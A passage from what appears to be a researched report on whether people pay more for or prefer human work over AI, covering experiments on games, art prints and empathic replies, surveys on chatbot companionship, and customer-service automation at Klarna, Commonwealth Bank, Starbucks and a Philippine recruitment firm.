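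Study 3 also tested whether customers would offer more if the money went to a person. One group learned that the human designer would receive what they offered, and another learned that their offers would not affect the designer's pay. Both groups' offers followed the same pattern. Customers had noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled who had designed 92.8 percent of the games.

The pooled result showed no premium for human design, but its margin of error is roughly 6 cents, so the true premium could be as high as 6 or 7 cents, about the size of the AI's whole lead among uninformed customers. The firmer finding is that any premium informed customers placed on human design was too small on average to outweigh the AI's better quality. The comparison also involved no price difference, and in a real market the AI's games would be much cheaper to make.

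The label was also a fairly weak test of preference for human work. It described a game as coming from "another participant who worked with an AI", so customers were choosing between AI with a human in charge and AI alone. People who care about handmade things might see little difference between the two.

About four in five of the designers in the experiment were at least moderately proud of their games, and they would have paid an average of 41 cents to do the task rather than skip it. After watching the AI design a game, people made games that customers rated as more fun and more creative, but they were slightly less proud of them.

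### Larger sums and things to keep

"No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production", a 2025 laboratory experiment by Lane, Pickard and Walker, found that consumers were indifferent to whether a human or AI had made a product. *Valuing AI Art*, a June 2026 plan by the same three and Timo Heinrich for a larger online version, set out auctions of art prints and of mugs printed with haiku. People might behave differently with an object they can take home than with a minute of play worth a few dozen cents.

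The researchers planned to give each bidder £12 and put bidders in groups of four. The highest bidder would win and pay the second-highest bid, a rule that makes it best to bid what the item is worth to you. They would use only pictures and poems whose origin people could not guess, so that bidders could learn it only from the label. Despite the indifference they had found in the laboratory, they predicted lower bids for AI work, and they chose a sample large enough to detect a gap of about 58 pence. The following month's working paper from Hamburg University of Technology, *A Silver Lining?* (2026), had a title that turned the earlier verdict into a question.

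The economist Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel ran an experiment in which people bid for physical art prints. They varied how much AI had been involved and whether a print was the only copy or one of many. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent, but that of AI-made work by only 21 percent.

Suppose a human print and an AI print are each worth $10 when there are many copies. If each becomes the only copy, the human print is worth $14.40, a gain of 44 percent, and the AI print $12.10, a gain of 21 percent. The human print now has a premium of $2.30, or 19 percent, although it started with none. The two gains alone don't show whether the prints actually started at equal value, so they show how much more scarcity adds to the human print's value but don't measure *h* directly.

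Imas's explanation is that people regard anything AI has touched as easy to reproduce, no matter how many copies the seller promises to make. His earlier work with Kristóf Madarász suggests why this matters. People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, picked at random, could not have it. Bidders were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. They partly wanted to have something that other people wanted and could not get.

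If Imas is right, human artists have an advantage in selling originals and small editions. This would do little to help an illustrator who licenses the same image to hundreds of websites, or a novelist who wants as many readers as possible. AI art could also still compete to some extent in the market for originals and small editions, since exclusivity raised the value of AI prints and Christie's buyers paid well for single AI works.

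### Why the results differ

The premium for human work seems to depend heavily on what people are buying. The experiments that found little or no price premium sold the end of a story and a minute of a game, which people consumed in private. Imas and Mandel sold an object that buyers could keep and that possibly nobody else would own. Abel and Johnson suggest that people may also pay extra for human writing to show others what they value, a motive their private experiment left out. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* (2026) compares human creative work with handmade furniture and predicts that such work will become an artisanal good. The comparison supports readings (b), a higher price, and (c), a paying niche, but not (a), because most people's furniture comes from factories.

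The maker's identity is a plausible second reason, but the evidence for it is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann used anonymous designers and note that their results may not extend to superstar markets such as music and books, or to buyers who come to know a particular maker. The protests by Kizuna AI's fans when her voice changed fit the idea that identity matters. Abel and Johnson's readers were told about Brown, a prize-winning author, and shown his biography, but offered no more when they thought he had written the story. However, reading a biography a minute earlier is very different from following someone for years, and few of the participants were likely to be Brown's fans.

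The preference for human work weakens when people have to spend real money, but it does not always disappear. Participants told Abel and Johnson that they would pay more for human writing, but they did not, which fits the general finding that people overstate what they would pay. The surveys and rating studies are therefore poor guides to sales. However, people in Imas and Mandel's experiment still bid more for human prints than for AI prints when they had to make an offer.

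Comparison with AI work does not fully explain why only some studies found a gain for human work. Horton and colleagues found that human art gains when AI art is beside it, which might account for the lack of an effect among Abel and Johnson's readers, who each saw a single label. But Conlon and Schwardmann's informed customers saw both kinds of game, and the human-made ones gained nothing measurable.

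The participants differed as well. Sultana and colleagues recruited only people who regularly look at creative work online. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited Americans from a site that pays people to take part in studies, and 83.4 percent of the people in their first study already used AI tools. People who earn small sums by the task may be unusually careful with a 50-cent bonus and unusually comfortable with AI. The bidders at Christie's and Sotheby's could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a picture because of the story behind it. Neither the paid participants nor the bidders are much like someone who buys a novel every month or a print for the living room.

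## Companionship and emotional support, 1966 to 2026

AI-generated pictures usually compete with pictures made by people, but a chatbot often has no human competitor, because someone who wants to talk at two in the morning may have nobody to call. This makes it hard to tell whether people who talk to chatbots prefer them to other people.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first chatbot, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program looked for key words in what the user typed, took the sentence apart using rules triggered by those words, and built its reply from the pieces. With a script called DOCTOR, it imitated a therapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, it answered,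 "Your boyfriend made you come here." The Weizenbaum Institute in Germany says he wanted to show how superficial such exchanges were and how easily a program could simulate understanding.

People confided in ELIZA anyway. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told the story to show how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. By 1976 he was telling it as a warning. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in Berry and Ciston (2024), he says he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program.

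Three psychiatrists who welcomed computer therapy predicted in 1966 that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, according to eMHIC, a digital mental health organisation. They expected the human therapist to help design and run it rather than be replaced by it.

In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to give some jobs to computers, even if computers could do them. A therapist or a judge needs to respect and understand another person, and he thought a machine that had never lived a human life could not. The book is sometimes read as a prediction that people would reject machines in such roles, but he wrote it partly because people had accepted ELIZA so readily, so the popularity of chatbots today does not refute him.

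In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), David Levy predicted that people would be marrying robots by about 2050. Sherry Turkle of MIT worried in *Alone Together* (2011) that people would settle for machines that gave the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship. Kai-Fu Lee took the other side in *AI Superpowers* (2018), listing psychiatrists and social workers among the jobs safest from automation because they depend on human contact. The psychologist Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem gave the most specific version of this view in 2025, saying that in moments that call for deep emotional connection, "people still want the human touch" (British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*).

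### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many American adults used chatbots for emotional support or companionship in 2026 range from 4 percent to more than half, mostly because surveys ask about different things. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February survey, found that 10 percent of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that a fifth of adults under 30 used them for emotional support, compared with 2 percent of those 65 and over.

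Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much higher figure, classing 27 percent of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but this includes people who chat with an AI to amuse themselves. Only 20 percent of the group, or about 5 percent of online adults, had turned to AI for company when lonely, which is close to Pew's 4 percent. Nine percent of the group had used it for romantic chat. The highest figure comes from a George Mason University survey in December 2025, in which 53.6 percent of 507 adults said they used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15 percent said they did so every day (OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*).

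Estimates for teenagers also differ. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, 12 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16 percent for casual conversation. The same year, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and that over half used one at least a few times a month. The two surveys probably defined "companion" differently.

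*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports that roughly 3 percent of conversations with general-purpose chatbots are emotional support, a small share of a very large total. It also reports tens of millions of monthly users for companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Most people who use AI socially, however, use an ordinary assistant. In the Elon survey, 83 percent of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8 percent had used Character.AI. Many seem to have discovered this use by accident while using a chatbot for something else.

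Some users of AI companions have become attached to them. In the Elon survey, 31 percent of companion users considered their AI a friend, and 24 percent said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less effusive in 2025, users complained that it sounded like a robot, and Sam Altman changed it back, according to Nautilus.

People use chatbots for emotional support even though many Americans disapprove. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, more respondents thought chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than thought they helped (Pew Research Center). Younger adults, the heaviest users, were also largely pessimistic.

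### Better replies, worse labels

In blind tests, people usually rate comforting replies from AI above those from humans. Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared doctors' answers to medical questions on a public Reddit forum with an AI's answers to the same questions. Medical professionals who did not know who wrote each reply preferred the AI's in 78.6 percent of 585 cases and judged it more empathetic. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reported the same advantage over trained crisis responders in experiments with 556 people. In a meta-analysis cited by Shi and colleagues, AI's short replies scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than humans'. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply is rated higher than about 71 percent of human ones.

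Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested replies on people who had the problem themselves, because judges reading about a stranger's problem may react differently. They asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, and sent each of them a reply written by either a human or an AI. They also varied the label, so some people who received an AI's reply believed a person had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood than the human replies did, but people rated replies lower when they thought an AI had written them.

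Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested the effect of labelling replies as human or AI in nine studies with 6,282 participants. All the replies came from AI, and only the label changed. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. It shrank when participants suspected that the human had used AI, which suggests that human comforters may lose some of their advantage as people come to expect that every message was written with AI help.

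AI labels also lower people's ratings of art, but the labelled work there is often no better than its rival. In emotional support the AI's work starts out better, so *Q* is positive in the condition *h* > *Q* + *C*, and the human premium, *h*, is sometimes too small to outweigh it. In two of the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, evaluators found the AI more compassionate even when they knew who had written each response. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that people preferred AI's relationship advice whichever label it carried, although 288 participants, or 31 percent, could not correctly recall the label they had seen.

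Several psychologists think people value human comfort because giving it takes time and emotional energy (Association for Psychological Science, *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*). *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) partly supports this. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort made people feel more cared for, especially when a human had written them. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, even though they knew it was an AI, apparently because its replies were longer and warmer.

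### Choosing whom to talk to

Ratings do not show whom people would turn to, and studies that let participants choose have had widely differing results. In four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose between a human's reply and an AI's, both truthfully labelled. Three of these used imagined misfortunes, such as arriving to visit a father and learning that he had died, and the fourth used events from participants' own lives. Shi and colleagues offered a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or another participant. Perry's team made the human slower to respond than the AI.

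| Study | Human option | AI option | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, imagined events | Written reply from a student, crisis responder or other person | Written reply at once | 57 to 62 percent of choices |
| Wenger and colleagues, own experiences | Written reply from a stranger, hours later | Written reply, hours later | 58 percent of choices |
| Shi and colleagues, own experiences | Live chat with a stranger | Live chat | 25 to 37 percent of people |
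| Perry's team, own experiences | Reply after a wait of up to two years | Reply at once | 40 percent of people |

Wenger and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence of a human premium. The two options cost the same, so *C* was zero, and in the first two studies participants rated the AI's replies more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Over 20 rounds they still chose the human more often than not, but the majority was a modest 57 percent, and a quarter of the people in the first study chose the AI most of the time. Participants in those studies also had nothing at stake because the bereavement was imagined, and some may have picked the human deck out of curiosity. The fourth study addressed that objection by using real experiences, and its result was about the same.

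The waiting experiment that Nautilus described is harder to interpret. Someone who will wait two years for a human reply cannot need it urgently. The 40 percent who would wait may have been expressing a principle, or saying that an AI's sympathy was worth nothing to them. The other 60 percent wanted the chatbot's reply at once, so most people no longer preferred a human when the delay was long enough.

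Most of Shi and colleagues' participants chose the machine, and the best predictors of the choice were how supportive and how judgmental they expected each partner to be. Those who picked the AI thought a human would be slightly more supportive but far more judgmental. A live conversation with a stranger may make people worry about judgment in a way that a written note does not. In a separate study by the same team, which asked about "a human" without specifying a stranger, 82 percent said they would choose a human to discuss personal issues and 25 percent said they would choose an AI (people could choose both). Many were probably thinking of a friend or a therapist.

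Shi and colleagues then assigned partners at random, regardless of which kind people had asked for. The AI, GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, received clearly higher ratings than human partners only from people who had wanted an AI. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI rated it about the same as others rated their human partners, and were somewhat more satisfied. A separate AI judge rated the replies equally empathic in both cases, so the difference was in how people perceived them.

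Afterwards, 70.1 percent of participants who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to return to one, and warn of a drift away from human contact.

The study's own figures suggest that the human conversations changed more minds. In the group that talked to an AI, 358 of 529 people (68 percent) had asked for one beforehand, and that share rose by only about two points afterward. In the group that talked to a stranger, 258 of 415 (62 percent) had asked for an AI, and that share fell by almost 17 points. People found strangers much less judgmental than they had feared. However, the researchers discarded conversations in which a partner dropped out or barely wrote, and more of these came from the human group, which probably made strangers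 look better than they would in practice.

A longer trial, run with OpenAI, supports the researchers' warning. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about assigned personal topics, assigned impersonal topics or anything they liked. Among the 981 people in the final analysis, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The shift was largest in the group assigned personal topics, where the share choosing an AI rose 11.6 points and the share choosing a human fell 10.3 points. The group assigned impersonal topics hardly changed, so familiarity with the software probably does not explain the shift.

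More than 2,500 people had enrolled in that trial, so those who stayed for the full month may have liked chatbots more than most. The researchers also recorded only what participants said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

### Loneliness

Short experiments and longer studies differ on how chatbots affect lonely people. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a review published by the maker of the Veisund app, reports that one brief chat with a companion bot relieved loneliness roughly as well as a conversation with a human. The review also describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Those who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and those who were lonelier went on to use chatbots more.

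Both findings can be true. A conversation may relieve an evening's loneliness and leave the cause in place, or it may take up time in which a person would have called someone. The 12-month study can't show which happens, because it didn't assign people to use chatbots. The month-long OpenAI trial had the same weakness on this point. Fang and colleagues (2025) reported that its heaviest users ended up lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum.

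In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 45 percent said chatbots had not changed how lonely they felt, 10 percent felt less lonely and 5 percent felt lonelier. The rest had never used one, so most users reported no change.

### Friends, therapists and carers

Few people seem to have replaced their friends with software. In a 2026 online Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, a third had an AI companion and 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which quotes a report by 404 Media. Even if the other 7 percent all had AI companions, nearly four in five of the young people with AI companions would still have a strong in-person friendship. Among American teenagers who use AI companions, 80 percent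 spend more time with real friends than with the AI, and 67 percent find talking to it less satisfying than talking to people (Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025)).

However, some people now confide in AI instead of another person. About a third of the teenage users in Common Sense Media's survey had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a real person. In South Korea, a recruitment company asked 1,110 young jobseekers whom they turned to first with a worry. Friends were named by 31 percent, AI by 26, family by 18 and romantic partners by 13, as 김 (2026) reports in *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*. The Korean survey doesn't show how many of those who chose AI would otherwise have told a friend and how many would have told nobody.

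Only 4 percent of the Korean jobseekers went first to a professional counsellor, so most of the conversations AI has taken over would probably never have been paid work. Therapists face more competition from AI among people who are seriously unwell. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with mental health, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

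Evidence on therapists' workloads since chatbots spread is thin, and a steady workload would be hard to interpret because demand for therapy in the United States already exceeded supply. In a 2022 survey by the American Psychological Association, six in ten practising psychologists had no openings for new patients. If a therapist has 25 weekly appointments and 40 people want one, ten of them could decide that a chatbot will do and she would still fill all 25, while her waiting list shrank from 15 to five. Her income would start to fall only after more than 15 had left. Full appointment books could therefore hide a large loss of demand for years, so it is too early to score Lee's forecast on reading (d), the number of people who earn a living from the work.

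AI can also help the people who provide emotional support. When an AI suggested improvements to messages written by volunteers on a mental health platform, readers often found the messages more empathic, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The three psychiatrists of 1966 imagined something like this arrangement, with the therapist in charge of the machine.

Paid carers for older people do much that a chatbot cannot, such as washing and lifting, so conversation programs test the prediction that people will prefer a human for only part of the job. ElliQ, an AI companion robot for older people, is meant to add to human company by prompting its owners to contact their families and keep up their social routines.

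### Preference or lack of choice

Critics argue that people who confide in a machine because they are lonely or poor have taken what was available, which does not show that they prefer it. Shi and colleagues note that people who often use AI for emotional support tend to lack human support, and one respondent to the Elon survey wrote, "I have no friends." Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, told the Association for Psychological Science that people who receive high-quality empathy from other humans would probably be less likely to turn to AI.

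The argument about poverty is the weaker of the two. Companionship use in the Elon survey was slightly more common among people with postgraduate degrees (32 percent) than among those who had not gone beyond high school (25 percent). Of the companion users with household incomes above $100,000, 44 percent used chatbots daily for some purpose, compared with 28 percent of those below $50,000. Therapy may still be too expensive for people well above the poverty line, but one would expect different figures if AI companionship were mainly a substitute for people who can't afford better.

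Loneliness is a stronger explanation, though it doesn't explain every case. Shi and colleagues' participants could have had a human listener immediately and for free, and most still asked for the AI, so lack of access can't explain their choice. They were avoiding judgment, and a friend or therapist might also judge them. But many of those who then met a stranger changed their minds, so some of the apparent preference for AI came from a mistaken fear of people.

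For a forecast, the reason people use AI matters mainly because it affects how long demand for AI will last. Loneliness, waiting lists and fees all enter the condition *h* > *Q* + *C* through *C*, the extra difficulty and expense of reaching a human. A person with a large human premium will still use a chatbot if no human is available, and would return to people if they became easy to reach. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), argues separately that AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's lives whether or not they would prefer empathy from a human.

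In the Elon survey, 59 percent of people who use AI socially said they would generally rather have a conversation with friends and family than with AI, 27 percent valued both similarly and 11 percent chose AI. That 11 percent is about 3 in 100 of all adult internet users. The question was about friends and family, who are unpaid, so the results do not show how many people would choose a paid listener over a free AI.

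## Customer service, from cash machines to AI agents

Most people who contact a bank or a shop want a problem solved, whereas people who confide in a chatbot want to feel heard, so one would expect a weaker preference for a human in customer service than in companionship. Customers still tell pollsters they want to deal with a person, and bankers heard much the same about cash machines in the 1970s and 1980s.

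### The "33% wall"

The first cash machines, installed in Britain and Sweden in 1967, gave out money on days when banks were closed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks Renew Effort to Quell Consumers' Aversion to ATMs*. American banks bought them during the 1970s, mostly because they feared falling behind their competitors. Customers were slower to adopt them. In 1985, only one in three Americans with a cash machine card used it. Banks had found this share so hard to raise that the industry called it the "33% wall", though another researcher put the share at 42 percent.

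Banks tried hard to get more customers to use cash machines. One Bank of America manager walked along the queue handing out $5 bills to entice people to try them. In 1974 the First National Bank of Atlanta named its machines Tillie the Teller and hired actresses to play her, and use rose from about 2,000 to 8,000 transactions per machine per month. A decade later the bank still could not get more than half of its 200,000 card holders to use them. Joyce Harrison, advertising director at a California savings bank, concluded that the machines were "never going to be used by everyone" and that her bank would always have to serve people who did not want them.

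Few of the objections had much to do with tellers. Bankers thought people mainly feared looking foolish if they made a mistake, or losing money to robbers and fraudsters. The machines also had a reputation for breaking down. One man queuing at a Los Angeles branch disliked people looking over his shoulder. A secretary at the same branch came closer to expressing a preference for human contact. She found the machines cold, enjoyed talking to people in the queue, and doubted that saving a little money would change her mind.

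Use was higher where the machines were more dependable. At Wells Fargo, 60 percent of card holders used them, against 35 percent at First Interstate, and the bank gave part of the credit to installing two machines at every location in case one failed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Automated teller wins kudos from bank customers* (1980) reported an "exploding consumer preference" for the machines in California. They could also do things that tellers did not. At Crocker Bank, almost a third of machine transactions were at weekends, and customers made more than half of them away from their own branch. The article opened with an anonymous joke that the machines never snicker at someone who withdraws three dollars, and the same fear of judgment later drew people to chatbots.

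Cash machines eventually became an ordinary way to get cash. By 2017 private companies owned most of those in the United States, and they put them in convenience stores, restaurants and bars for people who did not want to look for a branch. Harrison was right that some customers would never use one. But the 1985 figure was far from the natural limit of demand, because most of the reasons for avoiding the machines were faults that could be fixed or fears that could fade.

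### What customers tell pollsters

The modern evidence that customers want a person comes mostly from surveys. Gartner (2024), a business research and advisory company, surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023. Of these, 64 percent said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53 percent said they would consider switching to a competitor over it. Their biggest worry was that AI would make it harder to reach a person, ahead of lost jobs and wrong answers.

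In February and March 2026 the company surveyed 3,566 customers with different questions, so the two surveys do not show a trend. Gartner (2026) reported that 87 percent thought companies using generative AI must also offer access to a human agent, and half said that AI made their dealings with companies easier. People can insist on having access to a human agent even if they rarely use it.

In the 2026 survey, 49 percent of customers also said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company if the company had provided one, but only 7 percent had used one (Gartner, 2026). Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, blames bad experiences, after which only 27 percent of customers would try a chatbot again. Part of the gap must also come from counting the 7 percent as a share of all customers, including those whose company had no chatbot. The surveys here overstated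 people's willingness to use the machine, unlike those about art and fiction, which overstated their willingness to pay for human work.

Customers in the same survey were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot. If that ratio applies to the 7 percent figure, roughly a fifth of customers took their problem to a general AI system. They were avoiding the company's bot but did not object to help from a machine.

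Companies that sell to call centres also publish surveys, and their questions tend to draw answers that favour human agents. In a survey by Five9, which makes call-centre software, 86 percent of customers rated empathy and human connection above a quick response, the trade publication CX Dive reported in 2025. Customers had to choose between the two, and the question did not cover how long they would wait on the line for an empathetic person.

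Gartner (2025) forecast that no Fortune 500 company would have eliminated human customer service by 2028. This is a version of reading (c), a surviving niche, and a few dozen agents at each company would be enough to make it true. Kathy Ross, the analyst who presented the forecast, expected fewer human agents. Some executives made much bolder claims about AI. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, told Bloomberg in early 2025 that it could already do every job humans do.

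### Klarna

Klarna lets shoppers buy now and pay later, and many of its customers contact it to ask whether they have paid. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Fortune (2024), the bot was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and finishing them in two minutes on average, compared with 11 before. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. Repeat inquiries had also fallen by 25 percent, which Klarna attributed to fewer errors, though the drop could also include customers who gave up.

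In May 2025 Klarna started recruiting people again. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know that they could always speak to a human. The new staff would work remotely at hours that suited them, much as Uber drivers do, and Klarna planned to recruit students, professionals and some of its own customers.

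This was only partly a failure of automation, though many headlines called it one. The chatbot was still handling two-thirds of inquiries. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still AI-first and was not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents. The new agents were meant partly to replace Klarna's thousands of outsourced workers. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports Siemiatkowski's complaint that the headlines were wrong and that AI was getting more of the work.

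Later figures support him. By November 2025 he said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 7,000 to 3,000, and in early 2026 he expected it to fall below 2,000 by 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that he planned no layoffs because about 20 percent of employees leave each year. At that rate, Klarna would shrink from 3,000 people to 1,920 in two years if it replaced nobody, so his target leaves room for some hiring. On November 17, 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users an AI assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

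Accounts differ on whether anyone lost a job in 2024. CX Dive's 2025 report mentions layoffs. Siemiatkowski later said that Klarna had simply stopped using outsourced agents, whose employers moved them to other clients.

Klarna made its first change because of cost and its second because of poor quality. In a later interview reported by CX Dive, Siemiatkowski predicted that human contact would become the "VIP experience", comparing AI service to factory furniture, which made people appreciate the artisan kind. He called customers' satisfaction with the new agents "through the roof". But Klarna plans to offer a human to everyone who wants one, so its customers' choices do not show how much they would pay for one. The number who ask for a person would be better evidence of preference than satisfaction scores, which come from people who have already chosen one.

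### Commonwealth Bank

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that an AI "voice bot" would replace 45 customer service workers. It dropped the plan the next month and apologised. The bank told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment had not considered "all relevant business considerations". The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

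The episode shows only that the bank still needed its staff, though commentators have cited it as proof that customers want people. Calls might have risen because customers refused to deal with the bot, because the bot failed to solve their problems, or for reasons unrelated to it. The union had also been pressing the bank for weeks. The 45 jobs were a small part of a contact centre staff of about 2,400.

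A year later the bank made a much larger cut. By May 2026, a messaging system it had built with Microsoft was handling nearly nine in ten customer conversations without a human. In July, news outlets reported that hundreds of chat workers in South Africa had lost their roles. The workers, employed by the Johannesburg outsourcing firm Nutun, told Bloomberg that AI had gradually taken over their chats. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* cites an insider's estimate that the bank would save tens of millions a year.

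The bank had also hired people, adding more than 140 staff to its Australian contact centres since the start of 2026. In June it committed another A$140 million to customer service, partly for its branches (CommBank, 2026). Angus Sullivan, who runs its retail business, said customers wanted personal support when buying a home, facing uncertainty or responding to a scam. The bank was therefore using AI for routine chats and keeping human staff for the occasions when it expected customers to value them most. Unlike Klarna's customers, who can ask for a person, the bank's chat customers had no say in whether the workers in Johannesburg stayed.

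In November 2026 the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts from AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). The banks had announced multibillion-dollar profits, so any loss of customers did not appear large enough to hurt them.

### Starbucks

Starbucks gives the best support for the claim that customers value the staff themselves. It spent several years automating and standardising its work to run its cafes with fewer people, then decided this was a mistake. As Imas recounts, it is rolling back automation and putting more baristas in each store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and better seats had led more customers to sit and stay.

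Of the changes Starbucks made, only the handwritten notes clearly depend on a human. Armchairs and mugs make a cafe more pleasant whoever pours the coffee, and extra staff can also shorten the queue. Starbucks made these changes together, so even a large rise in sales would not show how much was due to the baristas. A cleaner test would add baristas to some stores and better seats to others. Still, Starbucks chose to spend more on labour despite thin margins, while neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank increased its labour spending overall.

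### Choosing an AI interviewer

A recruitment firm in the Philippines has run the largest experiment in which people could choose between a human and an AI (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI in Firms*). The firm randomly assigned some applicants for entry-level customer service jobs at large American and European companies to an interview with a human recruiter, and others to one with a voice agent called Anna AI. A third group could choose. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide. Applicants knew that a human recruiter would always decide whether to make an offer.

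Of the 13,079 applicants who made a choice, 78 percent chose the AI interviewer. Convenience probably explains much of this, since applicants could talk to the AI as soon as they were invited or at any time that suited them. The share was 82 percent among remote applicants and 69 percent among walk-ins, as one would expect if people already at the office saved less time. Attitudes to AI seem to have mattered less than convenience. Even among survey respondents who thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65 percent chose the AI interviewer.

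Some applicants did want a human interviewer. In the group with no choice, 5 percent ended the AI interview because they did not want to speak to a machine. Among applicants who could choose, those who picked a human scored slightly higher on the language and analytical tests. They may have expected to make a better impression on a person, but the experiment cannot show their reasons.

The firm's recruiters had wrongly predicted that the AI would conduct worse interviews and that fewer people would get and keep jobs. Recruiters made offers to 9.73 percent of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17 percent more likely to start work and stay at least a month. The AI covered 6.8 topics per interview, against 5.5 for human interviewers, and gave the recruiters more of the information they used to decide. *Voice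 AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel 2026), a revised version of the paper, adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally. They found the AI less natural, but about 3 percent of those it interviewed felt that it had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6 percent of those interviewed by a human. Offer acceptance was 92.1 percent after AI interviews and 93.6 percent after human ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The AI always identified itself, and this did not drive many people away, but the experiment cannot show how applicants would have rated it without the disclosure.

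Job applicants are unusual customers. They had reason to please the firm and paid nothing for the interview, and many probably cared more about getting the job than about the conversation. A human also made the final decision, which may be what applicants care about most. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review, reports two studies in which rejected applicants thought better of an employer when a human manager had reviewed the AI's decision. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended, but the two researchers had registered their design in advance and the firm had no part in the analysis.

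Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI agents were less effective than humans at collecting debts by phone. A job applicant wants the interview to succeed, but a debtor would often rather put the caller off, which may be easier when the caller is a machine.

### Bad automation or no human

A customer who avoids a chatbot may want a human, or may just want a chatbot that works. Suppose a caller only wants to save time and doesn't care whether a human helps her. She can wait 10 minutes for an agent, who solves the problem in 5. Or she can spend 2 minutes with a bot and join the same queue if it fails. If the bot fails often enough, she will save time by avoiding it.

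| Bot | Problems it solves | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Good bot | 90 percent | 3.5 minutes |
| Poor bot, with an easy route to an agent | 30 percent | 12.5 minutes |
| Poor bot that holds the caller for 10 more minutes before passing her on | 30 percent | 19.5 minutes |

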